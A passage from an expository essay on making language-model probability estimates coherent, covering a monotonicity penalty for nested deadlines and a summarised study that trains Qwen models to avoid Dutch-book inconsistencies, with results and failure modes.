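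For nested deadlines, this penalty depends only on the largest drop. With answers of 10%, 8%, 15% and 12%, it would at first push only the last two closer together. Once that gap had shrunk to two points, it would act on both pairs. If training moved the two answers in each pair by equal amounts, the result would be the same as with projection, including the implausible years of zero risk. Andrews proposes the penalty as a supplement to other training but does not test it.

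### Training against a Dutch book

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports such an experiment, although not with deadlines. It also shows that a bettor can profit when a model treats the style of a text as a clue to its author. Suppose a prompt in one style has an 80% chance of coming from an author who asserts a claim rather than one who denies it, and a prompt in another style has a 20% chance. A perfect predictor will give the claim 80% in the first context and 20% in the second. A bettor who sells half a unit at the higher price and buys half a unit at the lower one makes 0.30 whether or not the claim is true. More data wouldn't remove this profit, because the predictor is already perfect.

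One could object that the predictor is right to use style as evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's choice of wording or language for a question is no evidence about the answer. This reply is convincing when the question is in Russian rather than English, but less so when the user supplies a document, so the trainer has to decide which changes of context shouldn't affect the answer.

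Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the typical profit within one question format was too small to matter, and it was too small in all four models tested. There were larger contradictions between statements and their negations, and between Russian and English versions of a question, so the training targeted those. The training used token probabilities rather than written percentages.

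The first training experiment trained a small Qwen model to answer factual questions and penalized it for the available Dutch books. The median profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model became consistent without tracking the truth, and its accuracy on questions requiring a chain of inferences fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that the model failed either by giving everything a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

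Adding a Brier penalty on statements known to be true or false mostly fixed this. The results below are averages over ten runs. "Facts only" means training on factual questions without either penalty.

| Measure | Untrained | Facts only | Facts with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between the two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

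Eight of the ten runs avoided the earlier failure. Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but no more consistent. With the Brier penalty but no Dutch-book penalty, the profit was 0.118 on negations and 0.137 between formats. The Dutch-book penalty therefore accounts for all of the improvement between formats but only part of it on negations.

The gains carried over to some relations that the training hadn't used, such as inferring that A is older than C if A is older than B and B is older than C. In the first experiment, they did not carry over to combinations of two statements. Dragonevskiy also reports that the effect mostly held under a new wording of "not", though it depended somewhat on the wording. Monotonicity across deadlines is a different relation, so a trainer would have to include it in the training or at least test whether the gains carry over to it.

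The method was less stable on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. It removed the profit on negations, but in one of four runs, accuracy on new facts fell to about 51%. Even before training, this model was nearly certain of most of its answers, and Dragonevskiy concludes that part of its apparent coherence was overconfidence. Overconfidence could also look like coherence in answers about a list of deadlines, since a penalty for incoherence doesn't apply to a model that answers 0% for every period.
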